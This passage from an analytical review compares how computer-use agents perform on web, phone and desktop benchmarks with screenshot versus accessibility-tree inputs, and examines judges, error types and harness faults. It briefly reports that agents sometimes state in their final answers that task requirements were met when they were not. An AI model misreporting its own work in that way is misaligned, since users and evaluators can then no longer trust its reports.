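| AndroidWorld, tasks completed | GPT-4 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

On 104 web tasks, UGround led by two tasks with GPT-4 and trailed by three with GPT-4o. Neither difference is much larger than the noise between runs. When Pan and colleagues ran their own agent three times with each of six models, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 points. The exact version of GPT-4 also matters about as much as the type of input. SeeAct-V completed 23.1 percent of tasks with the April 2024 version. The text agent completed 21.1 percent with that version and 23.1 percent with the January 2024 version.

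With GPT-4o, the screenshot-only agent reached more key nodes but completed fewer tasks. This can happen because missing one key node fails the whole task. For example, suppose there are ten tasks with five key nodes each. An agent that completes four tasks and reaches no key nodes in the other six reaches 20 of the 50 in total, while an agent that misses one key node in every task reaches 40 but completes no tasks. A user who wants a form submitted needs an agent that can finish the task.

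SeeAct-V may have failed some of these tasks because of how it handles drop-down menus. The text agent can set a menu directly through code. Gou and colleagues removed that action from SeeAct-V to keep HTML out of every stage, so it has to open the menu and click an option, and they acknowledge that some menus are hard to operate with clicks alone. Any failure on such a menu counts against the screenshot-only agent, even though an agent could work from screenshots and still set menus through code.

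AndroidWorld offers the closest comparison of the five. Gou and colleagues started from M3A and used the same version of GPT-4, but removed the list of elements and replaced element numbers with coordinates. The resulting agent led by 0.4 points, which is less than one of the 116 tasks. (Scores can differ by half a task because some tasks give half credit for achieving one of two goals.) M3A did worse, at 25.4 percent, when it received labeled screenshots in addition to the text than with text alone.

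People complete 80.0 percent of these tasks, so both agents failed on many that a person can do. The agents' equal totals don't show how many of these failures were due to the type of input. One agent might fail where icons have no text description and the other where several buttons look alike, and they could still get the same score. A list of the tasks each agent failed would be more informative than the totals.

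With GPT-4o kept as the planner, replacing the original UGround with the later UGround-V1-7B raised the success rate on AndroidWorld from 32.8 to 44.0 percent, a gain of 13 tasks. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o as planner had gained only two. Gou and colleagues give no result for a structure-based agent with GPT-4o on this test, so the 44.0 percent is evidence of progress in grounding but does not show an advantage over accessibility trees.

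### Why recorded scores mislead in both directions

Zheng and colleagues measured how much an offline test understates agents' performance by marking valid alternatives as wrong. With textual choices for grounding, SeeAct completed 37.8 percent of 90 tasks on live websites, but it matched the recording at every step on only 3.3 percent of the same tasks in the offline test. When a human annotator did the grounding, it completed 51.1 percent live and matched the recording on 13.3 percent.

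This penalty differs between agents, so offline scores can rank them in the wrong order. FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained on Mind2Web recordings, completed 4.4 percent of whole tasks offline, compared with 1.1 percent for text-only GPT-4. On the live sites, GPT-4 completed 13.3 percent and FLAN-T5-XL 8.9 percent. A model trained on recordings probably learns the annotators' habits along with the tasks, and both raise its offline score.

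Pan and colleagues found a similar reversal on 40 tasks. MindAct, another model trained on the recordings, got 44.3 percent of recorded steps right, against 28.4 percent for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached 25.5 percent of key nodes, against 41.1 percent for GPT-4. The sites had changed since the recordings, which probably hurt the trained model more, so the scoring method may not explain the whole reversal.

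Offline tests also make agents look better than they are, because each step starts from a correct screen and a clean record of earlier actions. Li and colleagues note that the past actions in their recordings come from the annotator and most likely succeeded, while a real agent's history can contain failed clicks and the agent's false beliefs about what those clicks did. Offline tests therefore can't measure whether an agent would notice its own mistakes.

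### From single steps to long tasks

The earlier estimate for an agent with 99 percent step accuracy is one case of a general formula. If steps succeed independently with probability *p* and the agent never repairs a mistake, the probability of completing a task of *n* steps is

*P*(success) = *pⁿ*

The table compares a task of 30 steps with one of 318, which is in the range of OSWorld 2.0's long desktop tasks.

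| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 55% | 0.16% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 4% |
| 0.9978 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 73% |

To have even odds of completing 318 steps without a mistake, an agent needs a step accuracy of *p* = 0.5^(1/318), or about 0.9978, which is roughly one mistake in 460 steps. The difference between 0.98 and 0.9978 would be barely visible on a chart of step accuracy.

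The formula may also help explain why UGround-V1-7B gained so much on AndroidWorld even though it raised high-level step accuracy on AndroidControl only from 48.4 to 49.8 percent. If each step of a ten-step task becomes 3 percent more likely to succeed, the chance of completing the task rises by about a third, roughly the gain on AndroidWorld.

Li and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how much training data an agent would need. Completing a five-step task 95 percent of the time requires 99 percent accuracy on each step. Their training set had 13,604 demonstrations. By extending the trend in their results, they estimated that their text-reading model would need about 2 million demonstrations to reach that accuracy in familiar apps and 150 million in unfamiliar ones. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that recording more demonstrations would be a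 very expensive way to make agents reliable.

Each of the formula's assumptions can fail. For one, agents do repair mistakes. A click on a blank part of the page adds only one step if the agent notices it. If an agent with *p* = 0.98 repaired 89 percent of its mistakes, it would have an even chance of completing a 318-step task, not counting the steps the repairs take. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as submitting an expense claim with the wrong amount.

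Step success rates also differ between tasks, which an average doesn't show. Suppose an agent never fails a step in half of its 318-step tasks and succeeds at 96 percent of steps in the other half. Its average step success rate is 98 percent, but it completes about half of the tasks, rather than the 0.16 percent expected if every step had a 98 percent chance of success.

Other dependencies make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. If a grounding model can't recognize an icon, it will probably miss it every time, so trying again doesn't help. A wrong figure copied in step 20 can spoil a calculation in step 200 even if the agent does everything correctly in between. The agent also has more to remember as a task goes on, so *p* itself may fall.

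Finally, *p* differs from the step accuracy that an offline test reports. SeeAct-V scored 46.2 percent on AndroidControl's high-level steps, and at that rate it would complete 2 percent of five-step tasks. A very similar agent completed 31.0 percent of tasks on AndroidWorld. The two tests use different apps and tasks, but a gap this large suggests that many steps marked wrong would not have made the task fail.

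### Planning errors and grounding errors

Gou and colleagues examined 60 failures from each split of ScreenSpot, AndroidControl and Multimodal-Mind2Web. They excluded failures caused by mistakes in the test data and sorted the rest into planning errors and grounding errors.

Planning errors outnumbered grounding errors on all three benchmarks. Most often, the planner gave a good description of the wrong element. In other cases, it described something that wasn't on the screen, or its description was too vague for even a person to identify the element. Grounding errors made up a considerable share of errors only on ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screens, which have many unusual icons.

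Grounding had been SeeAct's main bottleneck, and UGround seems to have reduced its share of the failures, but the earlier results suggest that it was still not a minor problem on the web. When a human annotator did SeeAct's grounding, GPT-4's planning led to the right element in about 70 percent of recorded steps, compared with 44.8 percent when UGround did the grounding. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that about 30 in 100 steps failed because of planning and another 25 because of grounding. This estimate is rough, since the human result covers only 90 tasks and an older version of GPT-4, and people can understand descriptions that would confuse a model.

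A planning error can also come from misreading the screenshot. The screenshot is the SeeAct-V planner's only view of the page, so if the planner mistakes a disabled button for a working one or overlooks a small label, it will describe the wrong element and the failure will count as planning. Gou and colleagues attribute the most common error to a poor understanding of the task, the elements or both. If the planner misunderstood the task, an accessibility tree would probably not have helped. If it misread the screen, the tree might have prevented the error, for example by listing the button as disabled. Sorting failures by which model made the mistake doesn't separate these cases. Giving the same planner the same task with a different view of the screen would test the difference more directly.

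## Online-Mind2Web and AndroidLH: live websites and longer phone tasks

By early 2025, companies were reporting success rates close to 90 percent for agents on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that the agents were so reliable. On their harder test, Online-Mind2Web, four of six agents completed only about 30 percent of the tasks. Newer agents, including some that see only screenshots, do much better. On AndroidLH, a 2025 set of longer phone tasks, the best agent completed 40 percent.

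### Why earlier scores were too high

The high scores came from WebVoyager, which covers only 15 websites. A language model wrote many of its tasks, and they tend to be simple. To test how simple, Xue and colleagues built an agent that types one query into Google, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22 of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks.

WebVoyager's automatic judge added to the problem because it reads the agent's final answer, which sometimes says a requirement was met when the agent ignored it. With GPT-4o as the judging model, its verdicts matched human verdicts on only 73.9 percent of Online-Mind2Web runs.

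Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. One example, from Steel.dev's table of published scores, *Online-Mind2Web*, is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Xue and colleagues sort the tasks by the number of steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take at most five steps, the 143 medium tasks six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks eleven or more. The agent starts on the right website and is told not to use Google.

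At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the requirements in the task, rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score 3 or more. It then uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7 percent of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judging model.

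WebJudge is strict about filters. If the task asks for prices from $25 to $200, a filter of $0 to $200 counts as a failure. But it ignores the agent's final answer, because agents make things up. An agent that reaches the right page but misreads the price can therefore pass, so the test may miss some errors in reading the screen.

### Scores in 2025

The table shows the percentage of tasks that human judges marked as successful. The breakdown by difficulty comes from Steel.dev, except for Operator, whose medium and hard figures are derived from the averages that Xue and colleagues report.

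| Agent | Main view of the page | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Screenshot and HTML elements | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| Agent-E | Simplified page structure | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 28.0 |
| Browser Use | List of page elements | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Screenshot | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 29.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Screenshot | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 | 56.3 |
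| OpenAI Operator | Screenshot | 83.1 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 61.3 |

The two best agents worked from screenshots, but this doesn't show that screenshots are better. The three structure-based agents all ran on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5, which used screenshots, did no better. Claude 3.7 nearly doubled Claude 3.5's score with the same kind of input, so the model probably mattered more. Claude 3.7 was also allowed 50 steps, while the structure-based agents were limited to 25.

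Newer models helped the older structure-based agents only moderately. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 22 pairings of a model with either SeeAct or Browser Use. The best, SeeAct with GPT-5, completed 42.3 percent of the tasks.

Every agent did much worse on longer tasks. The average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. The number of steps alone probably doesn't explain the drop. If Claude 3.7's easy tasks averaged three steps, the *pⁿ* formula would predict success on about half of 20-step tasks, but Claude completed only a third of the hard ones. Hard tasks may also involve more conditions and less familiar parts of a site.

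Both kinds of agent also took more steps on the tasks they failed, mostly because they repeated actions or ran into pop-ups. Browser Use, Claude 3.7 and Operator all took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones.

Xue and colleagues classified Operator's errors and found that 57.7 percent involved wrong or missing filters and sorting, and 19.6 percent were navigation errors. The rest included skipped steps, such as filling in a form without submitting it, and misunderstandings of the task. Operator often overlooked a number or date in the instructions, or entered the wrong range. It made these mistakes even though it routinely rechecked the task's requirements and often corrected its own filters. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

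These categories describe the result of an error, and the same result can have several causes. An agent might set the wrong price range because it forgot the limit, misread the page or couldn't drag a slider to the right value. HTML access might help with the last two causes but not with a forgotten limit.

### Scores in 2026

The finding that even the best agents fail about four tasks in ten is now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports a 92.8 percent success rate using screenshots alone. As of April 2026, Steel.dev lists only one higher score, 97.0 percent for a newer version of Browser Use.

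These scores depend heavily on the judge. Browser Use and OpenAI each used its own judge, and OpenAI has not published its runs. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier paper in which GPT-5.4 scored only 83.4 percent, also from screenshots. Yutori's Navigator agent scored 78.7 percent with human judges and 64.7 percent with WebJudge. The choice of judge can even change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use beat Claude 4.5 by 69.0 to 55.0 percent with human judges, but lost by 57.3 to 59.3 percent with WebJudge.

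Even 83.4 percent is far above Operator's 61.3, so screenshots don't prevent an agent from completing most of these tasks. Small open models still score about as low as most agents did in 2025. In *BrowserForge* (2026), the score of a model with 9 billion parameters rose from 29.3 to 38.0 percent after training on 20,000 recorded runs.

The decline on harder tasks has become much smaller on Online-Mind2Web, but it reappears on longer tasks. *Odysseys* (2026) introduces 200 tasks drawn from the browsing histories of 248 people. The tasks span several live websites, such as comparing products across shops or planning a trip. Lu and colleagues compare GPT-5.4 working from screenshots with the same model in their own system, CUAWright. In CUAWright, the model writes code to control the browser, reads the output as text and gets a screenshot only when it requests one. The table gives success rates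 in percent.

| Benchmark | How GPT-5.4 works | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Screenshots and coordinates | 89.9 | 81.0 | 76.6 | 83.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Code in a terminal | 90.3 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 88.1 |
| Odysseys | Screenshots and coordinates | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 |
| Odysseys | Code in a terminal | 95.6 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 77.5 |

The two versions are level on the easy Online-Mind2Web tasks but differ by 66 points on the hard Odysseys tasks. This is strong evidence that the software around a model can determine whether it completes a long task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screenshots, because the terminal agent gets different information, acts through code, and can save notes in files to reread later. Testing a screenshot-only agent that can save notes, or a structure-based agent that can't, would help separate these effects.

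The smaller difference on Online-Mind2Web is less certain because Lu and colleagues took the screenshot agent's score from another paper. WebJudge also needs screenshots, so they had the terminal agent save some at important moments, which let the agent choose part of the evidence used to judge its success.

### Changing websites and misplaced clicks

Live websites change, and this affects every kind of agent. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the 2023 Mind2Web collection, 47 percent had become impossible or had outdated recorded solutions. They promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, so agents tested at different times may face slightly different tasks. Browser Use blames its few remaining failures on unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and websites that have changed.

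In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. The agent had actually succeeded in 10.7 percent of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7 percent. Among the real failures, mistakes in planning and in checking results were more common than mistakes in carrying out actions and finding elements.

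A screenshot agent can also fail because of faulty software between the model and the page. In *WebFovea*, Han (2026) entered such an agent in a contest on live websites four times, using Claude Opus 4.6 each time. Changes to the surrounding software raised its score from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100.

The most damaging fault was in coordinate scaling. The model chose the right places to click, but it received a smaller image than the software assumed, so every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the screen. A version that fixed this and made some other changes raised the agent's successes on 24 practice tasks from 8 to 20.

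Other faults came from the limits of screenshots and coordinate clicks. Some drop-down menus never appeared in the screenshot because the browser draws them outside the page. Some clicks inside embedded charts had no effect. In another case, a click inside an embedded page worked, but the software reported that nothing had changed, so the model abandoned a correct action.

Han solved these problems by letting the software read and operate the page's structure. The model still chose its actions mainly from screenshots, but the final agent is not strictly screenshot-only because the model also received short text messages about what each action had done and could request a little of the page's text.

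### AndroidLH

*Mirage-1* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AndroidLH because the researchers thought existing tests such as AndroidWorld focus on short tasks in a single app. AndroidLH has 30 tasks in 12 Android apps. Most combine several AndroidWorld tasks, for example creating a contact, calling that person and then sending a text message. The researchers score tasks as AndroidWorld does, but also report a completion rate, the share of subtasks completed.

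AndroidLH's tasks are long only compared with AndroidWorld's. One task is to turn off Wi-Fi and turn on Bluetooth. Nearly all the published completion rates are multiples of 1/63, which suggests that there are 63 subtasks, or about two per task.

The table gives results as percentages for agents that use GPT-4o as the planner. OS-Atlas is another grounding model, and UI-TARS serves only as a grounding model here. The last column shows the success rate after the team added Mirage-1, their system for planning with stored skills.

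| GPT-4o's view of the phone | Method of finding the target | Subtasks completed | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with Mirage-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Choice from a list | 38.1 | 20.0 | not tested |
| Screenshot and tree | Set-of-Mark labels | 31.7 | 23.3 | not tested |
| Screenshot | OS-Atlas | 27.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Screenshot | Aria-UI | 31.7 | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| Screenshot | UGround | 39.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
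| Screenshot | UI-TARS | 42.9 | 26.7 | 40.0 |

Xie, Li and colleagues give two explanations for the low scores. The first is that agents plan poorly, choosing each action with only the final goal in mind instead of dividing it into smaller goals. The second is that recorded training data differs from running apps, whose layouts and buttons change with updates. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes agents that do well on single steps but often fail at long sequences.

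### How Mirage-1 stores and uses skills

Mirage-1 keeps a library of skills at three levels. An execution skill is a record of one completed task, such as searching for the weather in London on April 1. GPT-4o compares the screenshots before and after each action and notes the action's purpose. It then combines similar records into a core skill, which is a reusable function such as `search_weather(location, date)`. A meta skill groups related functions, such as all those for searching the web.

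When the agent receives a task, it works as follows:

1. Software finds the meta skills most similar to the user's goal, and GPT-4o picks one.
2. GPT-4o uses the core skills in that group to divide the goal into sub-goals, such as adding a contact and then texting them.
3. For each sub-goal, GPT-4o looks at the screenshot and describes an action. The grounding model supplies the coordinates.
4. At regular intervals, GPT-4o predicts what a proposed action would change, using the execution skills as examples, and scores it from 0 to 10. If the score is below 5, the agent must propose another action.

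The phone library starts with 1,000 recordings from an older dataset, Android in the Wild. To add experience from running apps, GPT-4o invents 200 new tasks, and the agent practises them before the test. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. Each move here is a whole sub-goal, which the skill library suggests. From state *h*, the search chooses the sub-goal *g* with the highest value of

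*Q*(*h*, *g*) + *c* √( ln *N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h′*)) )

*Q* is the estimated value of the sub-goal, based on how often it has succeeded. *N*(*h*) is the number of visits to the current state, and *N*(*h′*) is the number of visits to the state the sub-goal leads to. The second term is large for sub-goals the agent has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets the weight of this term. GPT-4o's ranking of the sub-goals guides the first choices, before there are any results.

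After each attempt, the reward *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent has already tried the sub-goal *n* times, the software updates its value to

*Q* ← (*nQ* + *R*) / (*n* + 1)

A sub-goal that worked once in two attempts has a value of 0.5, and another success raises the value to 0.67. A person checks whether the whole run succeeded before the software adds it to the library. On 30 practice tasks, this search collected 41 percent more skills than ordinary tree search and 2.8 times as many as exploring without a search tree.

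### Results and ablations

Mirage-1 completed three or four more AndroidLH tasks with each grounding model. The "79%" in the paper's summary is a relative gain, from five tasks to nine with OS-Atlas. On AndroidWorld the success rate rose by 4 to 10 percentage points, and on Mind2Web-Live the agent completed two or three more of the 104 tasks. Another phone agent, Mobile-Agent-E, completed 33.3 percent of AndroidLH, one task fewer than Mirage-1's 36.7 percent in the same comparison, so a skill library may be only one of several ways to improve planning.

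Xie, Li and colleagues also tested the agent on AndroidWorld with parts of the library removed. They did not repeat this test on AndroidLH, where the results would be more informative about long tasks.

| Skills available | AndroidWorld tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9 |
| From practice in running apps only | 34.5 |
| From recordings only | 37.9 |
| Execution skills only | 32.7 |
| Execution and core skills | 35.3 |
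| Core and meta skills | 38.8 |
| All | 42.2 |

General skills helped far more than records of particular tasks, which is consistent with the agents planning poorly. The evidence for a gap between recordings and running apps is weaker. Skills from old recordings raised the score by 6.0 points on their own, so much of their content still applied. Practice added another 4.3 points, but more experience might have helped even if there were no gap. The differences are also small, since one AndroidWorld task is worth 0.9 points.

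### Screenshots as a possible cause

On AndroidLH, GPT-4o completed six tasks with the accessibility tree and five to eight with screenshots alone, so there is little reason to attribute the failures to screenshots. The tree-reading agent needs no grounding model, so its failures can't be due to errors from a grounding model trained on recordings.

The sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference. If an agent completes 8 of 30 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 to 44 percent, which includes both the tree-reading agent's 20.0 percent and Mirage-1's best score of 40.0 percent.

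On AndroidWorld, which has almost four times as many tasks, GPT-4o did better with the accessibility tree. It completed 41.9 percent of tasks with the tree, compared with 31.9 to 37.1 percent with screenshots and the four grounding models. Gou and colleagues later reached 44.0 percent with screenshots, using GPT-4o and UGround-V1-7B, so the earlier gap was probably due more to weaker grounding models than to the use of screenshots.

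Xie, Li and colleagues added Mirage-1 only to screenshot agents. If a tree-reading agent gained just as much from its skill library, both kinds of agent would share the weakness in planning, but if it gained much less, the screenshot agents might have needed the library partly to make up for what they couldn't see. The Online-Mind2Web results don't show which explanation is right either, because the six agents differed in models and software as well as input.

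## OSWorld, EntWorld and HealthAdminBench: the same tasks with different inputs

Researchers can test how much an agent's view of the screen matters by keeping the tasks and the model fixed and changing only the input. In most such experiments, screenshots alone gave the lowest scores. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because researchers often also changed other things, such as the actions the agent could take.

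### OSWorld in 2024

Xie and colleagues compared four inputs on OSWorld's 369 tasks, which use Chrome, LibreOffice and other programs on an Ubuntu computer. The agents had at most 15 steps per task and received one of the following:

- a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels
- the accessibility tree as text
- the screenshot and the tree together
- a screenshot with Set-of-Mark labels and a list of the labeled elements

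With the first three inputs, the agent clicked by writing coordinates. The tree gave the position and size of every element, so an agent that read it could calculate where to click, while an agent with only a screenshot had to estimate the position from the image. With Set-of-Mark, the agent gave a label's number instead. The raw trees could contain millions of tokens, so software first removed hidden and unimportant elements.

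The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. For the tree alone, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V.

| Model | Screenshot | Tree | Both | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V or GPT-4 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | not tested | 4.4 | 6.7 |

Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.4 percent, so every agent was far behind people whatever its input.

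On OSWorld, OpenAI's models did more than twice as well with the accessibility tree as with screenshots, and adding a screenshot to the tree did not improve their results. The tree probably helped mainly by supplying the positions of elements, which GPT-4o was poor at judging from an image, as its ScreenSpot score shows. No input was best for every model, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better with screenshots than with the tree, and Set-of-Mark improved its results but made GPT-4o's worse. Xie and colleagues suspect that Set-of-Mark's labels clutter busy screens such as spreadsheets, where every cell gets a box.

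The 101 tasks that involve several programs show no clear pattern either. GPT-4V completed 6.0 percent of them from screenshots and GPT-4 completed 3.0 percent with the tree, but GPT-4o completed 5.6 percent from screenshots and 7.6 percent with the tree. Each difference amounts to two or three tasks.

Despite the low scores, Xie and colleagues expected screenshots to be the best input in the long run, partly because even a shortened accessibility tree can take tens of thousands of tokens.

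### The same tasks with a newer model

*A11y-Compressor* repeats part of this comparison with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The agents attempted 358 OSWorld tasks, again with at most 15 steps. Each agent had two attempts at a task, and the task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded.

The researchers' main interest was in improving the tree. Their software rewrites it in three stages:

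1. It separates pop-ups from the page behind them. It looks for elements that have just appeared and for words such as "cookie" and "accept".
2. It removes duplicates and shortens long text. It also replaces each element's corner position and size with the position of its center, which is a safer place to click.
3. It sorts the elements by their place on the screen and groups them into regions such as the toolbar and the main content.

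They also tested LineRetriever, an existing method in which a second model selects the lines of the tree that seem relevant.

| Input | Tasks completed (%) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0 | not compared |
| Plain tree | 15.6 | 8,758 |
| Tree shortened by LineRetriever | 15.1 | 3,096 |
| Compressed tree | 20.7 | 1,910 |

Compressing the tree led to more successes. It also cut the tree's average length in the spreadsheet program from 30,181 tokens to 3,438. The gain did not come from any single stage, since grouping alone or separating pop-ups alone lowered the score to 13.4 percent and removing redundancy alone left it at 15.6 percent. The researchers wrote their rules after studying 145 screens from the kinds of programs that OSWorld uses, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar software.

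On the 93 tasks that involve several programs, all four inputs led to the same score, 10.8 percent. Either the input mattered little on these tasks, or other difficulties stopped the agents before the input could matter.

### A consent notice on an airline's website

One task was to search for a flight from New York to Chicago on the Delta Air Lines website. A privacy notice covered part of the page. To close it, the agent had to turn on two switches and then click "Confirm My Choices".

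The screenshot agent recognized the notice and decided to close it. It clicked at (520, 828), intending to hit the "Confirm My Choices" button, but the notice stayed open. The agent kept missing until it ran out of steps.

The agent with the plain tree never dealt with the notice. It saw that the departure airport was wrong and clicked that field at (401, 229), which was behind the notice. As in the earlier example of the cookie notice and the Submit button, the tree didn't show which elements were in front.

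The agent with the compressed tree received the notice's elements in a separate group. It first tried to close the notice, then turned on the required switches and clicked the button at (995, 900), which closed the notice.

The LineRetriever agent closed the notice by accident. According to the appendix of *A11y-Compressor*, the agent could not tell from the selected lines that the notice was there, so it too clicked on the field behind the notice. When nothing happened, it switched to the keyboard, moved the focus to the browser's address bar and reloaded the page, and the notice disappeared.

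The researchers attribute the screenshot agent's failure to poor accuracy in locating the button. The coordinates suggest another explanation. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. On OSWorld's screen, the agent's answer of (520, 828) would therefore mean

*x* = 520 × 1920 / 1000 ≈ 998

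*y* = 828 × 1080 / 1000 ≈ 894

This is within six pixels of (995, 900) in each direction, where the other agent clicked the button. The model may have found the button correctly, but the software may have treated its answer as pixels. *CutVerse* (2026), a video and audio editing benchmark that uses a model from the same family, converts these positions into pixels. The agents that read a tree would not have had this problem, because they could copy pixel positions from the text.

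A correct click might not have closed the notice immediately, because the switches were still off. But the agent would have been pressing the right button and might have worked out what was missing.

If the same fault affected every run, the 7.0 percent is weak evidence of what the model can do with screenshots. An agent that misses most of its clicks could still complete some OSWorld tasks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 15 percent of them require only a terminal, and that an agent could replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts in another 30 percent. The screenshot agent did indeed do best on operating-system tasks, completing 20.8 percent of them. It completed none of the spreadsheet or email tasks.

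This fault doesn't affect the comparison between the plain and compressed trees. It also didn't cause the plain-tree agent's failure to deal with the notice. That failure comes from a real limitation of the tree.

### EntWorld: both inputs together

Screens in business software are often crowded, and their text descriptions are often incomplete. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,756 tasks in six business systems, including software for managing customers, projects and computer equipment. In every task, the agent only has to find information, not change it.

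EntWorld tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two fine-tuned versions of it. EntAgent-SFT was trained on recordings of successful runs, and EntAgent-RL is EntAgent-SFT after further training by trial and error. The table shows the average success rate across the six systems, in percent.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | EntAgent-SFT | EntAgent-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 10.7 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
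| Accessibility tree | 27.2 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Both | 22.3 | 48.2 | 53.7 |

Every model did worst with screenshots alone. After training, the screenshot and tree together worked best, but the original model did better with the tree alone than with both. Similarly, adding a screenshot to the tree didn't help OpenAI's models on OSWorld, and the M3A agent did worse on AndroidWorld when it received labeled screenshots in addition to text. Models seem to need training before they can make good use of two descriptions of the same screen.

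The trained agents' results also exaggerate the benefit of combining the inputs. Mo and colleagues trained EntAgent-RL with screenshots and text together, then took one away for the test. An agent trained on only one input might have learned to manage without the other. On EspoCRM, the customer-management system, training lowered the agent's success rate with screenshots alone from 13.8 to 5.2 percent, while raising it with both inputs from 33.4 to 70.0 percent.

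The screenshot condition is also a poor test of a screenshot-only agent as defined here. EntWorld's agents choose an element by its number instead of giving coordinates, and Mo and colleagues print instructions that describe a screenshot with a numbered box around each element. Either the screenshot agents received the same labels and were using Set-of-Mark, which depends on the page's structure, or they had to give numbers they couldn't see.

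Mo and colleagues conclude that the tree alone is inadequate for older business software because it is often incomplete. Their results support this most clearly for ZenTao, a project-management system and the only one of the six systems where all three models did better with screenshots than with the tree. EntAgent-RL completed 19.3 percent of ZenTao tasks with screenshots, 14.4 percent with the tree and 56.1 percent with both. On EspoCRM, the same agent did ten times as well with the tree as with screenshots. Mo and colleagues did not measure how complete each system's tree was, so the tree's poor result on ZenTao could have another cause.

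EntWorld can't show whether the choice of input matters more on longer tasks. It gives results by task length only for agents with both inputs, and those figures are probably percentages of all 1,756 tasks rather than of the tasks of each length. If so, they depend on how many tasks of each length there are. EntAgent-RL's figures of 17.4 percent for short tasks, 16.0 for medium and 23.5 for long add up to 56.9, its overall success rate, and the figures for two of the other three agents add up in the same way.

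### HealthAdminBench: a tree that real software rarely provides

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) simulates four systems that hospital staff use: a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. A typical task is to look up a patient's diagnosis, download the supporting documents, ask the insurer to approve a treatment and write the confirmation number in the patient's record. The 135 tasks have 1,698 subtasks in total, and a task counts as completed only if the agent gets every subtask right.

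In Bedi and colleagues' main results, where every agent saw only screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own computer-use tool did best, completing 36.3 percent of the tasks. In a separate test, they gave the same model an accessibility tree, using the benchmark's own software, and it completed 51.9 percent.

The table compares the three ways of running Claude, all with the same kind of general advice on using the systems. The first row is calculated from Bedi and colleagues' reported differences between agents.

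| Software | Input | Subtasks completed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | Screenshot | 55.4 | 14.8 |
| Anthropic's tool | Screenshot | 78.4 | 36.3 |
| The benchmark's own | Accessibility tree | 89.7 | 51.9 |

With the benchmark's own software, replacing screenshots with the accessibility tree gained 37 percentage points. Several factors besides the change from image to text could have contributed to the gain.

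The tree was unusually good because it identified each element by a label that web developers add for automated testing, such as `login-button` or `download-auth-letter`. These labels are unique, don't change and often describe what the element does. The tree agents also received advice on how to work out a menu option's label from the menu's label. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that real hospital and insurance systems rarely provide labels like these, and that agents relying on them may fail when the software changes.

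The tree also covered the whole page. A screenshot shows only what fits in the window, so the screenshot agent had to scroll to see the rest, and each scroll used one of its limited steps.

The agents also had different actions. The tree agent had single commands for downloading a file, uploading a file and going back to the previous page, while the screenshot agent had only a mouse and keyboard. The file commands matter because more than half of the insurance-approval tasks and all of the equipment-order tasks involve transferring documents.

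A model can do much better with screenshots when the surrounding software is different. With Anthropic's tool, the model scored 21.5 points higher than with the benchmark's own software (95 percent confidence interval, 13.3 to 29.6). GPT-5.4 gained about as much from OpenAI's tool, rising from 5.9 to 26.7 percent.

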